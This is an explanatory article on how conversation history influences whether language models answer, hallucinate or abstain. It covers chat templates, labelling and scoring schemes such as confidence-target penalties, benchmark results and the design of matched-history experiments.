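# How earlier conversation turns affect whether a language model answers or says it does not know

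## What abstention is and how earlier turns reach the model

A language model abstains when it withholds an answer because it does not know, is unsure, or finds the question unanswerable. A model that answers a question beyond its knowledge often gives a false answer, which much of the literature calls a hallucination. People ask chat assistants many of their questions mid-conversation, and the earlier turns may affect whether the model answers or abstains.

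Suppose a tester asks a model "What is Christoph Schlingensief's occupation?" in three separate chats. Schlingensief was a German film and theatre director, well known in Germany but much less so elsewhere. In the first chat, nothing comes before the question, and the model replies that he was a director. In the second, the model has already answered "I don't know" to three other obscure questions, and it says it doesn't know this one either. In the third, the model has given fluent, confident answers to the same three questions, and it replies that Schlingensief was a Swiss architect. In each chat, the question about Schlingensief is the final question, and all the turns before it are the history.

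These three replies do not yet show an effect of the history. Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so two fresh chats could also produce a director once and an architect the next time. An effect is a difference in how often the model answers correctly, answers falsely or abstains, over many final questions and repeated runs, when only the history differs. A change from "I don't know" to "I'm not sure" does not count, because the model abstains either way. The history must also not give the answer away. If one of the fluent answers had mentioned Schlingensief's films, a correct final reply would show only that the model can use information from earlier in the chat. Without the fresh chat for comparison, we could not tell whether a gap between the other two chats came from extra abstention after the admissions of ignorance or from extra answering after the fluent replies.

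### How a chat becomes one text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates how probable each possible next token is, and software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step. A chat model works the same way, so software must turn the conversation into one sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers who run open models, explains how. The software stores the chat as a list of messages, each with some content and a role, commonly system (standing instructions), user or assistant. A template then joins the messages into one sequence and inserts markers that show whose turn it is. The markers vary between models, even those built on the same base, and a model that receives the wrong ones performs much worse. For many models, the template also ends the sequence with a marker that opens an assistant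 turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

In the chat with three admissions of ignorance, the model receives a marker for the user, the first obscure question, a marker for the assistant, and "I don't know". The other two pairs follow in the same format, then the question about Schlingensief and the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model's reply is the text it adds after that marker. Its earlier replies are part of the input for this new reply, just as the final question is.

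The large commercial services work this way too. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer normally sends the full history with every request, because the interface keeps nothing between requests. In an example from OpenAI's guide to harmony, the chat format of its gpt-oss models, a user asks for 2 + 2, the model replies that it is 4, and the next input contains both messages and a new question about 9 / 2. Both companies also let the developer store the conversation on the server instead of sending it again, but the history still counts as input, and OpenAI bills it as such when a request continues from a stored response. A tester who wants a fresh chat therefore needs to send a request with no earlier messages and no link to a stored conversation.

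The role markers show that a turn belongs to the assistant, but not who wrote it. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant turns need not come from Claude, its model, and may be synthetic. Experiments on conversation history depend on this. An experimenter can write "I don't know" into the assistant's turns for a model that would have answered all three questions, then swap in confident answers while keeping the user's questions the same. A scripted turn is an assistant turn written by the experimenter.

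Scripted and genuine turns can still differ in whether they include reasoning, which many recent models write out before they reply. In the harmony format, developers should normally drop that reasoning from the history once the model has given its final answer, unless it led to a tool call, such as a web search. Some OpenAI models, however, can take in the available reasoning from earlier turns. With these models, a genuine "I don't know" may come with the reasoning behind it, while a scripted one has none, so results from scripted turns may apply less well to them.

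### Learning from the context

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, and a conversation does not change them. The model's replies can still follow patterns in the conversation, because the probability of each new token depends on all the text before it. If the last three questions were each answered with "I don't know", a fourth "I don't know" is a natural continuation, and the same is true of confident answers. Researchers call this in-context learning, though "learning" is used loosely, since the pattern does not affect the next chat unless someone puts the same text into it.

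*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, describes work that places sample questions in the prompt, some with answers and some with abstentions, to show the model when to abstain. Earlier turns of a conversation have much the same form, so a user who happens to begin with three hard questions unintentionally supplies such samples.

Some models may not copy the pattern, because training on conversations also shapes their replies and could teach them to judge each question separately. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly earlier turns influence the reply.

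### Abstentions, refusals, guesses and false answers

The literature often uses "abstention" more broadly than the definition above. Wen and colleagues' survey (*Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, June 2025) defines it as refusing to answer a query for any reason, and traces the reasons to the query, the model's knowledge and human values. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) adopts this scheme and illustrates it with pairs of prompts that differ in one place. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous, and adding "2006" makes it clear. "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" is about an invented book, and changing the title to *Pride and Prejudice* makes the question easy. A request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock becomes harmless when the topic is changed to planning a week's meals.

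In the narrower sense, a model abstains when it doesn't answer because it lacks the knowledge, is unsure, or has been asked an unanswerable question. "I don't know what Schlingensief did for a living" is an example. A reply such as "I can't help with picking locks" is a policy refusal, which the model gives because of a rule or possible harm, and it may well have the information. Anyone who studies what a model does when it lacks knowledge has to exclude policy refusals.

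Abstentions and policy refusals can be hard to tell apart. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, call them "knowledge-based" and "safety-based" refusals and note that the replies look alike. One of their templates asks how to find a given target's phone number. A model might decline because the target is fictional and has no number, or because the target is real and sensitive and the number is private. "I can't provide that phone number" would fit both cases, so a grader has to look at the question and the stated reason as well as the words "I can't". Anthropic's interface helps in some cases, since a response that ends with the stop reason "refusal" includes a field naming the policy category. A tester who doesn't separate the two could conclude that a model has become more careful about facts when it has become stricter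 about rules.

The opening words are a clue, though not a safe one. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) has a list of typical first words of an abstention, with continuations such as "I cannot determine", "Unfortunately, I don't have enough" and "Beyond my knowledge". A longer version of the list adds seven openings that could just as well begin a real answer. Wen and colleagues distinguish five things that the wording of an abstention can convey:

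- the model cannot assist;
- the question itself is faulty;
- there are several views, and the model prefers none of them;
- there is a risk, so the answer is cautious and comes with a disclaimer;
- the knowledge or certainty for a concrete answer is lacking.

Searching for "I don't know" would find some replies of the last kind but miss most of the others. For example, "There is no novel of that name" is a sensible way to avoid naming an author, but it contains no admission of ignorance. Wen and colleagues classify a reply that ignores the question or replaces it with another as a failure to follow instructions, not as abstention.

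Partial abstention combines a disclaimer with a guess, as in "I can't say for certain, but he may have been a theatre director." The guess gives the user a usable answer if it is right, and the disclaimer warns them that it may be wrong. These replies complicate tests of how earlier turns affect abstention, because a conversation could move a model from plain answers to hedged ones, or from plain abstentions to hedged guesses. If the tester labels replies only as "answered" or "abstained", the result will depend on which label hedged replies get, so the tester should decide that before seeing them.

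A false answer is a wrong answer stated as fact when the model could have abstained, such as "Christoph Schlingensief was a Swiss architect." "I'm not sure, but he may have been a Swiss architect" contains the same mistake, but it is a partial abstention because it expresses doubt.

### Questions nobody can answer and questions this model cannot answer

Wen and colleagues give "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" as a question whose answer no person or model could know. Another of their examples, the question about Schlingensief's occupation, has an answer that anyone can look up. It is hard only for a model whose training data had little about him, so whether a question like this counts as "unknown" depends on the model. A small model may fail where a large one succeeds, so a tester has to find out separately for each model which questions it cannot answer.

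This difference affects what a test can measure. Any definite answer to the question about 2050 counts as false, so a history that produces more abstentions can only improve the score. On the question about Schlingensief, an abstention may replace a false answer or a correct one, and replacing a correct one is over-abstention. A model that says "I don't know" to everything would get full marks on a test with only unanswerable questions. Detecting over-abstention requires questions with known answers, some of which the model gets right in a fresh chat.

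Some questions fall between the two classes. Itai and colleagues classify the question about the invented novel as a limit of the model's knowledge, although no person could name the novel's author either. This makes some sense, because an invented title and a real but very obscure one can both be absent from the training data. But the difference matters for scoring, because only the real novel has an author whom the model might name correctly.

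Earlier turns can also change a question's class. "What causes the symptoms?" is incomplete in a fresh chat but may be answerable once the user has described an illness. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" stops being ambiguous in a conversation about the 2006 film. In such cases, a good model should change its reply. Wen and colleagues point out that research on judging queries has mostly looked at single queries or simple contexts, and that earlier turns can affect whether a later question is answerable or acceptable. To study the subtler influence of earlier answers and admissions of not knowing, a tester needs a final question that means the same thing with or without the history.

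### What the model knows and how sure it must be

Here, a model "knows" a fact if it reliably gives the right answer when asked. Knowing a fact in this sense does not determine whether the model will answer, because a model can answer when its confidence is low or abstain when its confidence is high.

Wen and colleagues write the decision to abstain as a function r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y a possible response. A value of 1 means full abstention, 0 means the system gives the response, and values in between mean partial abstention. The decision depends on three other functions, each ranging from 0 to 1: how answerable the prompt is, a(x); how confident the model is in the response, c(x, y); and how well the prompt and response agree with human values, h(x, y). The system abstains if any of the three is 0 and answers if all are 1. In other cases, the designer chooses a rule, such as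 a weighted average or a cut-off. In a chat, x includes the conversation history, so earlier turns can affect all three functions.

The scheme is an ideal, and an ordinary chat model has no separate part for each function. It still helps to distinguish the model's confidence in its best answer from its answering threshold, which is the confidence it needs to answer instead of abstaining. Some systems set this threshold explicitly by estimating a confidence score and abstaining when the score falls below a fixed value. In most chat models, an observer can only infer the threshold from the replies. It may well be low, since common grading schemes can award a point for a guess but not for "I don't know".

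Suppose a model's confidence in the answer "director" is 60%. It answers if its threshold is 50% and abstains if its threshold is 75%. If the model has already said three times that it does not know something, those turns might raise the threshold from 50% to 75% without changing the confidence. They might instead lower the confidence to 40% without changing the threshold, if the text now reads like the output of a system that knows little. The user sees "I don't know" in both cases. Earlier turns could also make the model more likely to answer. A conversation about German theatre could raise the confidence to 80% by making the right associations more likely, while three fluent answers on unrelated subjects might only lower the threshold, so that the model states weak guesses as facts.

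A single reply cannot show whether the model's threshold for answering rose or its knowledge improved. Over many questions, a higher threshold removes the least certain answers, including correct ones, whereas better knowledge can reduce false answers without removing correct ones. A calculation on questions with known answers can separate the two effects. In the extreme case, a model would copy "I don't know" from the history regardless of the question. It would give no false answers, but it would also abstain on easy questions such as the capital of France.

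## Counting false answers and abstentions

A tester needs counts of correct answers, false answers and abstentions to tell whether a model is more cautious or more knowledgeable. The tester asks the model short questions with one checkable answer and labels each reply as correct, false or abstained. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, made this three-way scheme common. One of its questions is about the years in which the Mexican general Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. A grader can check those dates against an answer key, whereas an explanation of why he lost power could be partly right.

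### Questions, answer keys and labels

Longer replies are harder to label than short answers because they can mix true and false statements, as in a biography with thirty true statements and one wrong date. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) counts any reply with at least one falsehood as an error, but adds that it would be natural to consider how many errors the reply contains.

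The answer key also needs checking. The Jais Team's *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on six open language models for Arabic, mentions a test item whose key gives NATO 15 members, although the alliance has 32. A correct answer to this item is counted as false. The team had three language models review 15 Arabic test sets and removed the items that all three flagged as flawed, 5.3% of the total.

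A correct reply gives the answer in the key, in any wording. A false reply gives a definite answer that conflicts with the key. A request for more context counts as an abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chat models what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were false. Asking where the user had seen the abbreviation would have counted as an abstention. Policy refusals and replies that break off before the answer need separate labels and are not counted in the rates below.

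### From counts to rates

Let C be the number of correct replies, I the number of false ones and N the number of abstentions. Four rates follow:

- accuracy = C / (C + I + N)
- attempt rate = (C + I) / (C + I + N)
- accuracy among attempts = C / (C + I)
- hallucination rate = I / (I + N)

Suppose two models reply to the same 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 70 |
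| False | 10 | 20 |
| Abstained | 40 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 70% |
| Attempt rate | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy among attempts | 83% | 78% |
| Hallucination rate | 20% | 67% |

Model B gives more correct answers than Model A and also more false ones. It gives only twice as many false answers, but its hallucination rate is more than three times as high because the rate leaves out every question that the model got right. Of the 30 questions that Model B did not answer correctly, it gave false answers to 20.

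Published rates don't all use the same denominator, so a reader has to check the denominators before comparing two rates. In a figure in their 2026 paper, for example, Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination rate" to mean false answers as a share of all questions. By that definition, B's rate is 20%, the same as A's rate in the table.

The hallucination rate can also fall while the number of false answers stays the same. If a conversation makes model A abstain on 20 questions that it would have answered correctly, it gives 30 correct answers, 10 false answers and 60 abstentions, and the rate drops from 20% to 14%. The user still gets 10 false answers and loses 20 correct ones. Anyone who measures the effect of earlier turns should therefore report all three counts along with the rate.

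Real models can differ even more than A and B. Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on two of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% falsely, and abstained on 63.2%. For o4-mini, the figures were 20.6% correct, 76.8% false and 2.6% abstentions. So o4-mini was almost five percentage points more accurate but gave nearly four times as many false answers. The hallucination rates were 25% for GPT-5-mini and 97% for o4-mini.

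SimpleQA also has an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy among attempts, which equals 2C / (2C + 2I + N). Model A scores 63% and model B 74%. The F-score penalizes false answers only slightly, and here it still ranks model B, which abstains less often, above model A.

### How graders go wrong

Researchers usually have another language model label the replies. A program that looks for an exact string would reject "3/2" where the key has "1.5", and the Jais Team found that models often do not follow instructions to answer in a fixed format. A language model can find the answer anywhere in the reply, but it may grade it wrongly. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such graders sometimes accept long, incorrect solutions even in mathematics, which favours a model that guesses at length.

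Hedged replies are especially hard to sort into the three labels. Kalai and colleagues call their scheme deliberately simple and say that evaluations should also handle wordings such as "I would guess...". Graders will label a hedged wrong guess as false if they look mainly for a name or date, and as an abstention if they give more weight to the opening words.

The way a grader counts hedged answers can make the conversation history seem to have an effect when it has very little. Imagine a model that gives 50 correct answers, 30 false ones and 20 abstentions in a fresh chat, a hallucination rate of 30 out of 50, or 60%. After a few scripted admissions of ignorance, it gives the same answers but puts "I'm not sure, but" before ten of the false ones. A grader that checks for the correct name still finds 60%. A grader that goes by the opening words counts those ten as abstentions and finds 20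 false answers and 30 abstentions, or 40%. The change in tone is worth knowing about, but users still get the same wrong names. If hedged correct and hedged wrong guesses have separate labels, the tester can see the change and calculate the rate both ways.

Ordinary grading errors can also distort a comparison, even when the grader treats all replies alike. Suppose it mistakes 5% of abstentions for false answers. GPT-5-mini abstains often, so this would add about three points to its share of false answers and raise its hallucination rate from 25% to 29%. The same error would change almost nothing for o4-mini. A history that produces more abstentions therefore gives the grader more chances to make this mistake, which hides part of the history's effect.

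Researchers can check the grader by having people label a random sample of replies from each version of the conversation and comparing their labels with the grader's. Both the people and the grader should see only the final question, the answer key and the reply. If a grader first reads three scripted admissions of ignorance in the earlier turns, it might count an ambiguous reply as an abstention.

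### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for either a false answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring is one reason models still state falsehoods after so much work on the problem. Their argument has two parts, one on how the tendency to guess arises and one on why it persists.

The tendency to generate false statements arises in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. A model that assigns probabilities to statements can also serve as a classifier that counts every statement above a certain probability as valid and all others as errors. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that, for a model whose probabilities fit its training text reasonably well, the share of errors among the statements it generates is at least about twice this classifier's error rate. The classifier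 can do well where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling, but birthdays have no pattern. A model that has never read a person's birthday cannot tell the true date from the 364 wrong ones, so it will generate wrong ones.

For such arbitrary facts, the authors derive a lower limit in a simplified setting. Let s be the share of training examples that contain the only answered instance of their question, m the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, n the number of training examples, and δ a measure of how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate after pretraining is at least

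s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − δ.

With dates, 2/m is about half a percentage point, and the term with n shrinks as the training data grow. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the data, the model should therefore give false birthdays at least about 20% of the time. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears in the data many times. This lower limit holds even if the training text has no errors and contains many instances of "I don't know". But it applies only to pretraining, and later training can teach a model to abstain. The paper gives the example of a program that answers from a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know", and so would never hallucinate.

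Under right-or-wrong grading, an abstention earns 0 points, and a guess with probability p of being correct earns p points on average. Since p is above zero for at least one possible answer, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is. After pretraining, developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and finished models, so a model that guesses has an advantage at each step.

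Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that does not meaningfully help the user scores 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6. An honest abstention could well score lower than an invented answer.

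### Confidence targets

Several national exams have taken points off for wrong answers to discourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for language models and stating the rule in the question. The model is told to answer only if its confidence is above a target t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a false answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

The penalty makes the target t the right threshold for answering. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2), and 9 at t = 0.9. At t = 0 there is no penalty, so the scheme is ordinary right-or-wrong grading. Giving t points for an abstention and none for a false answer leads to the same choices.

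At t = 0.5, model A from the table scores 50 − 10 = 40 points and model B scores 70 − 20 = 50, so B wins. At t = 0.75, A scores 50 − 30 = 20 and B scores 70 − 60 = 10, so A wins. They tie at a penalty of 2, or t = 2/3, because two thirds of B's additional answers are correct. B attempts 30 more questions than A and gives 20 more correct answers and 10 more false ones. The additional answers are worth having only if the user accepts a confidence of two thirds or less.

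The same calculation works for one model under two conditions. In their 2026 *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues also ran SimpleQA with an instruction to make a best guess when unsure. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, which put it ahead of o4-mini, and its false answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. About one in eleven of the additional answers was correct, compared with more than two in five of those it gave without the instruction, so GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. A tester can compare a fresh chat with a chat that has a history in the same way, by counting the additional false answers for each additional correct one.

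Stated targets also make it possible to check whether a model answers whenever its chance of being right exceeds the target t and abstains otherwise. If it does, its counts of false answers and abstentions should change as t changes. This behaviour is called behavioural calibration. A later section covers whether announcing a reward for abstention makes models give fewer false answers.

### Does better scoring lead to fewer false answers?

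To show that scoring affects which techniques look worthwhile, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers a SimpleQA question twice, independently, then judges whether the two replies agree. If they do, it gives the first reply. Otherwise, it abstains.

On Gemini 3 Pro, the remedy cut false answers from about 28% of questions to about 9%, but it also lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%. Accuracy fell for the other three models too, so a developer who goes by accuracy would reject the remedy. If each false answer loses 1 point, Gemini's average score per question rises from 0.43 to 0.52, and the other three models' scores also rise.

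These gains appeared even when the question did not mention the penalty, so the penalty reversed the verdict on the remedy without being stated. The paper gives other reasons for stating it. Without a stated penalty, a cautious model and a bold one can each be best at a different penalty, and developers would have to agree on how bad an error is. The paper also reports that the remedy helps when the question announces that there is no penalty. In that case, however, a changed procedure had the model pick the better of its two answers where it would otherwise have abstained, so the gain is little evidence about abstention.

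The experiment compares scores but does not train a model under the new scoring. It gives developers a reason to adopt methods that reduce false answers, but it does not show how much false answers would fall if they did. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations.

Another objection is that people disagree about what a hallucination is, as InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) notes. Some define hallucinations as statements without a basis in the training data or the prompt, others as plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues reply that their lower limit holds for both definitions, because they assume error-free training data, in which a false statement can have no basis. Their proof therefore doesn't depend on which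 of the two is used, but a tester still has to choose a definition. Short questions with an answer key make the choice easier, since a grader can check an answer without knowing where it came from.

The paper acknowledges that users rarely state how confident a model should be before it answers. A test without a stated confidence target is therefore closer to ordinary use, and most experiments on conversation history use such tests. Whoever reads the results then chooses how heavily to penalize a false answer. A wrong guess at an abbreviation does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift, so it makes sense to report scores for several penalties.

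### What counts as confident

Three-way grading counts any answer worded without a hedge as confident. This takes little effort and matches what the user sees, but the lack of a hedge is weak evidence that the model would give the same answer again. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

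Another method is to ask the model how likely each answer is to be correct. If the model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are correct. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports how far models depart from this as a calibration error, which was above 70% for most models when Kalai and colleagues looked at it. They explain why this error cannot replace a count of false answers. A model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated but hallucinates on every question, while one that always answers correctly with 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration and never hallucinates. Asking for a probability may also make a model more cautious than in an ordinary chat, so a tester should make the same request in every version of the conversation.

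One can also ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Made-up dates tend to vary, as Kalai's birthday did, while well-known facts stay the same. The two-reply remedy relies on this difference, but it misses false answers when the model repeats the same mistake. In three of the four models, roughly a third of the false answers remained after the check. In Claude Opus 4.5, about two thirds remained, as false answers fell from 30% to 20% of all questions. That model already abstained on about a third of the questions, so it may have made fewer wild guesses for the check to catch.

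Measuring agreement takes more work than the other methods, because every question needs several replies and a comparison. In a test of conversation history, each repeat also has to start from the same history. Answers from a single chat would not be independent, because the first answer would be part of the model's input for the second.

### Recent scores

SimpleQA Verified, a 2025 revision of SimpleQA, has 1,000 questions. The Jais Team ran it on their own models and many others, turning on reasoning mode where available and using a Gemma 4 model as the grader. They report the F-score and a "non-hallucination rate", which is 1 minus the hallucination rate. We can use these two figures and the number of questions to calculate how many answers of each kind a model gave. The table shows these counts for six models and the points they would have scored under two confidence targets.

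| Model | Correct | False | Abstained | Accuracy among attempts | Hallucination rate | Points at t = 0.5 | Points at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 752 | 248 | 0 | 75% | 100% | 504 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 722 | 276 | 2 | 72% | 99% | 446 | −106 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 548 | 439 | 13 | 56% | 97% | 109 | −769 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 256 | 272 | 472 | 48% | 37% | −16 | −560 |
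| MiniMax-M3 | 215 | 433 | 352 | 33% | 55% | −218 | −1,084 |
| Jais 3 (375B) | 30 | 63 | 907 | 32% | 6% | −33 | −159 |

The largest Jais 3 model has by far the best hallucination rate, which the Jais Team present as its main difference from other models. It gives the fewest false answers, but it attempts only 93 questions and gets 63 of them wrong. A user has much better reason to believe an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash than one from Jais 3, although Gemini's hallucination rate is 100%. The Jais Team acknowledge that their model answers fewer questions about obscure facts than the strongest models.

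Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost the same number of false answers, 272 and 276, but their hallucination rates are 37% and 99%. The rates differ because Claude abstained on 472 questions and GPT-5.6 Sol answered nearly all of them, mostly correctly.

A model with a negative score would have done better by abstaining on every question. At t = 0.75, only Gemini stays above zero. This is a hard standard for models that were not told about the penalty, but Kalai and colleagues found much the same when they stated the penalty. All four of their models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9.

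A model's hallucination rate can vary greatly between benchmarks. AA-Omniscience, also from 2025, covers 42 topics in six domains and allows abstention. According to the Jais Team, Gemini 3.8 Flash never abstained on SimpleQA Verified, but on AA-Omniscience it abstained on 54% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The open model Nemotron 3 Ultra had a hallucination rate of 97% on SimpleQA Verified and 17% on AA-Omniscience. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was high on both, at 99% and 94%, while it answered 71% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly. A rate from one set of questions is therefore a poor baseline for a test that uses different questions.

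The language of a question can also affect whether a model answers or abstains. The Jais Team had SimpleQA Verified translated into Arabic and checked by humans. Claude Sonnet 5 gave 249 correct answers in Arabic, almost as many as in English, but its false answers rose from 272 to 445. The Jais 3 model gained 24 correct answers and 157 false ones. Claude's similar number of correct answers suggests that it knew about as much in both languages but was more likely to answer in Arabic. The graders may explain part of the gap, since the team names the Gemma model as the judge for English only. Still, tests of conversation history should look for this kind of shift from abstentions to false answers, which accuracy alone would not show.

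### Reasoning and unanswerable questions

Every question in SimpleQA has an answer, but AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues published in 2025, includes many questions on which a model should abstain. Its 20 datasets include questions that nobody can answer yet, leave out necessary details, rest on a false premise, depend on personal judgement or need more recent information than the model has. The researchers tested 20 models and found that training models to reason lowered their abstention performance by 24% on average. Performance also fell in mathematics and science, where developers train reasoning most heavily.

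Newer reasoning models differ widely in how often they abstain. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions, and the Jais 3 models abstained on 80% to 94% of the SimpleQA Verified questions that they did not get right. GPT-5.6 Sol, at a very high reasoning setting, did so on fewer than 1%. A reasoning model can therefore abstain often, but these figures do not refute the 24% finding, because they compare different models on answerable questions.

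A model that guesses at obscure facts may still reject a question's false premise. On HalluScore, an Arabic benchmark in which 266 of 621 questions have a false or unanswerable premise, the Jais Team report 82% accuracy for GPT-5.6 Sol and 71% for their own largest model. Researchers would have to test the same model before and after reasoning training, on both answerable and unanswerable questions, to learn whether that training still makes abstention worse.

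## Designing a fair test of a conversation's effect

A fair test changes the conversation history and nothing else. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose several hundred final questions with checkable answers, including some that the model gets right in a fresh chat and some that it gets wrong.
2. Write the histories.
3. Match them in length, number of turns and topic.
4. Give the model the same permission to abstain, or none, in every chat.
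5. Sample several replies to each final question after each history.
6. Compare every question with itself across the histories.

### Matched histories

A full test has six versions of the chat. In one, nothing precedes the final question. In the other five, the assistant's earlier turns contain neutral filler, correct answers, false answers, admissions of ignorance or policy refusals. Comparing the version with no earlier turns to the filler version shows whether simply having an earlier conversation makes a difference. Correct and false answers sound equally confident, so if their effects differ, the model has probably detected the mistakes. Comparing admissions of ignorance with policy refusals shows whether the model only repeats "I don't know" or becomes less willing to answer in general.

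Two of the histories could look like this:

| User's earlier question | Reply in the history of correct answers | Reply in the history of admissions |
|---|---|---|
| What was Ida Noddack's occupation? | Ida Noddack worked as a chemist. | I don't know Ida Noddack's occupation. |
| What was Käthe Paulus's occupation? | Käthe Paulus worked as a balloonist. | I don't know Käthe Paulus's occupation. |
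| What was Paul Nipkow's occupation? | Paul Nipkow worked as an engineer. | I don't know Paul Nipkow's occupation. |

Both conversations end with "What is Christoph Schlingensief's occupation?" The user's questions are identical, and every scripted reply has six words. None of the three people in the earlier questions worked in film or theatre, so the correct answers don't hint at "director". To write the history of false answers, the tester only has to change each person's occupation, for example by calling the chemist a painter.

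Policy refusals are harder to include, since no plausible rule stops a model from naming a dead chemist's profession. Testing them requires earlier questions that could draw all four kinds of reply, such as questions about the birthdays of little-known living people. A model might give the right date, give a wrong one, say it doesn't know, or decline for privacy reasons. It also helps to write many sets of earlier questions, because with only one set, the effect might come from something peculiar to those three people.

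Replies with the same number of words can still differ in token count. *Lost with a Map* (2026) describes a stricter kind of matching. In its paired dialogues, a user might ask for a restaurant or hotel in one price range and later switch to another. The user's last message confirms the switch in one dialogue and cancels it in the other. Everything before that message is the same, so the original request occupies the same token positions in both dialogues, but it is out of date in the first and valid in the second. Someone testing abstention can count tokens in the same way and adjust the scripted replies until the counts match.

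An experiment can easily change two things at once by accident. The experiments in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) included a confident claim in an assistant turn and a claim from an insistent user. Some models abstained less after the assistant's claim, and some abstained more after the user's. But the speaker and the wording changed together, and the insistent user also asked the model to confirm the claim, so the results don't show which of these mattered. Four versions of the conversation, with either the user or the assistant making the claim tentatively or firmly, would separate the effect of the speaker from that of the wording.

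The permission to abstain has to stay the same too. If it comes at the start of the chat, a longer history puts more text between it and the final question, so it is safer to include the permission in the final question. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) gave models mathematics problems one piece per turn. Every reply had to end with either a number or a status line requesting more information, whether or not the model could see its earlier replies.

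### Scripted turns or the model's own

Scripted turns let the tester control exactly what the history contains and use the same history for every model. But the model did not write these turns, and some models can detect this. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) replaced assistant turns in existing conversations with text from other sources and tested 14 models. Claude Opus 4.6 was best at telling replaced turns from original ones, with an AUROC of 0.80. This is the probability that a model rates a random replaced turn as more suspicious than a random original one, and guessing would give 0.5. Almost none of the models mentioned the replacement when they were simply continuing the conversation, so a normal-looking reply doesn't show that a model took the scripted turns for its own.

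Text the model did not write may also affect its reply directly. According to *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), when an experimenter starts a model's reply with words that differ from what it was about to write, the entropy of its output rises. Higher entropy means that the model spreads its probability over more possible tokens. A scripted earlier turn is not quite the same as a scripted start to the reply, but a similar effect could change how often the model abstains, whatever the turn says.

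Some scripted histories are probably more foreign to the model than others. For a model that rarely abstains, three admissions of ignorance are more unusual than three confident answers, while the reverse may be true for a cautious model. A difference in results between the two histories could then come from how unusual each one is for the model. With an open model, the tester can calculate the probability the model assigns to each scripted turn and choose wordings with similar probabilities.

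Turns that the model wrote itself avoid this problem and are closer to ordinary use. But a model mostly says "I don't know" to hard questions, so a history with many genuine admissions also has many hard questions. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) includes an experiment of this kind, in which the same final question follows a series of answerable, unanswerable or mixed questions. If the model abstains more after unanswerable questions, the reason could be the questions or its own replies to them.

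A compromise is to sample the model's replies to the same earlier questions many times. On borderline questions, the model will sometimes answer and sometimes abstain. The tester can build one history from the answers and another from the abstentions. Both histories then contain the same user questions, and the model wrote every reply. This method takes many samples and works only for borderline questions, but if it gives the same result as scripted turns, the scripting is unlikely to be the cause of that result.

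### Isolating the assistant's turns

Another approach starts from a finished conversation, changes only the assistant's turns and has the model write the last reply again. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, did this for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving mathematics problems, in which the user gave the instructions piece by piece. They kept the user's messages and replaced each earlier assistant reply with "Acknowledged". Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1.

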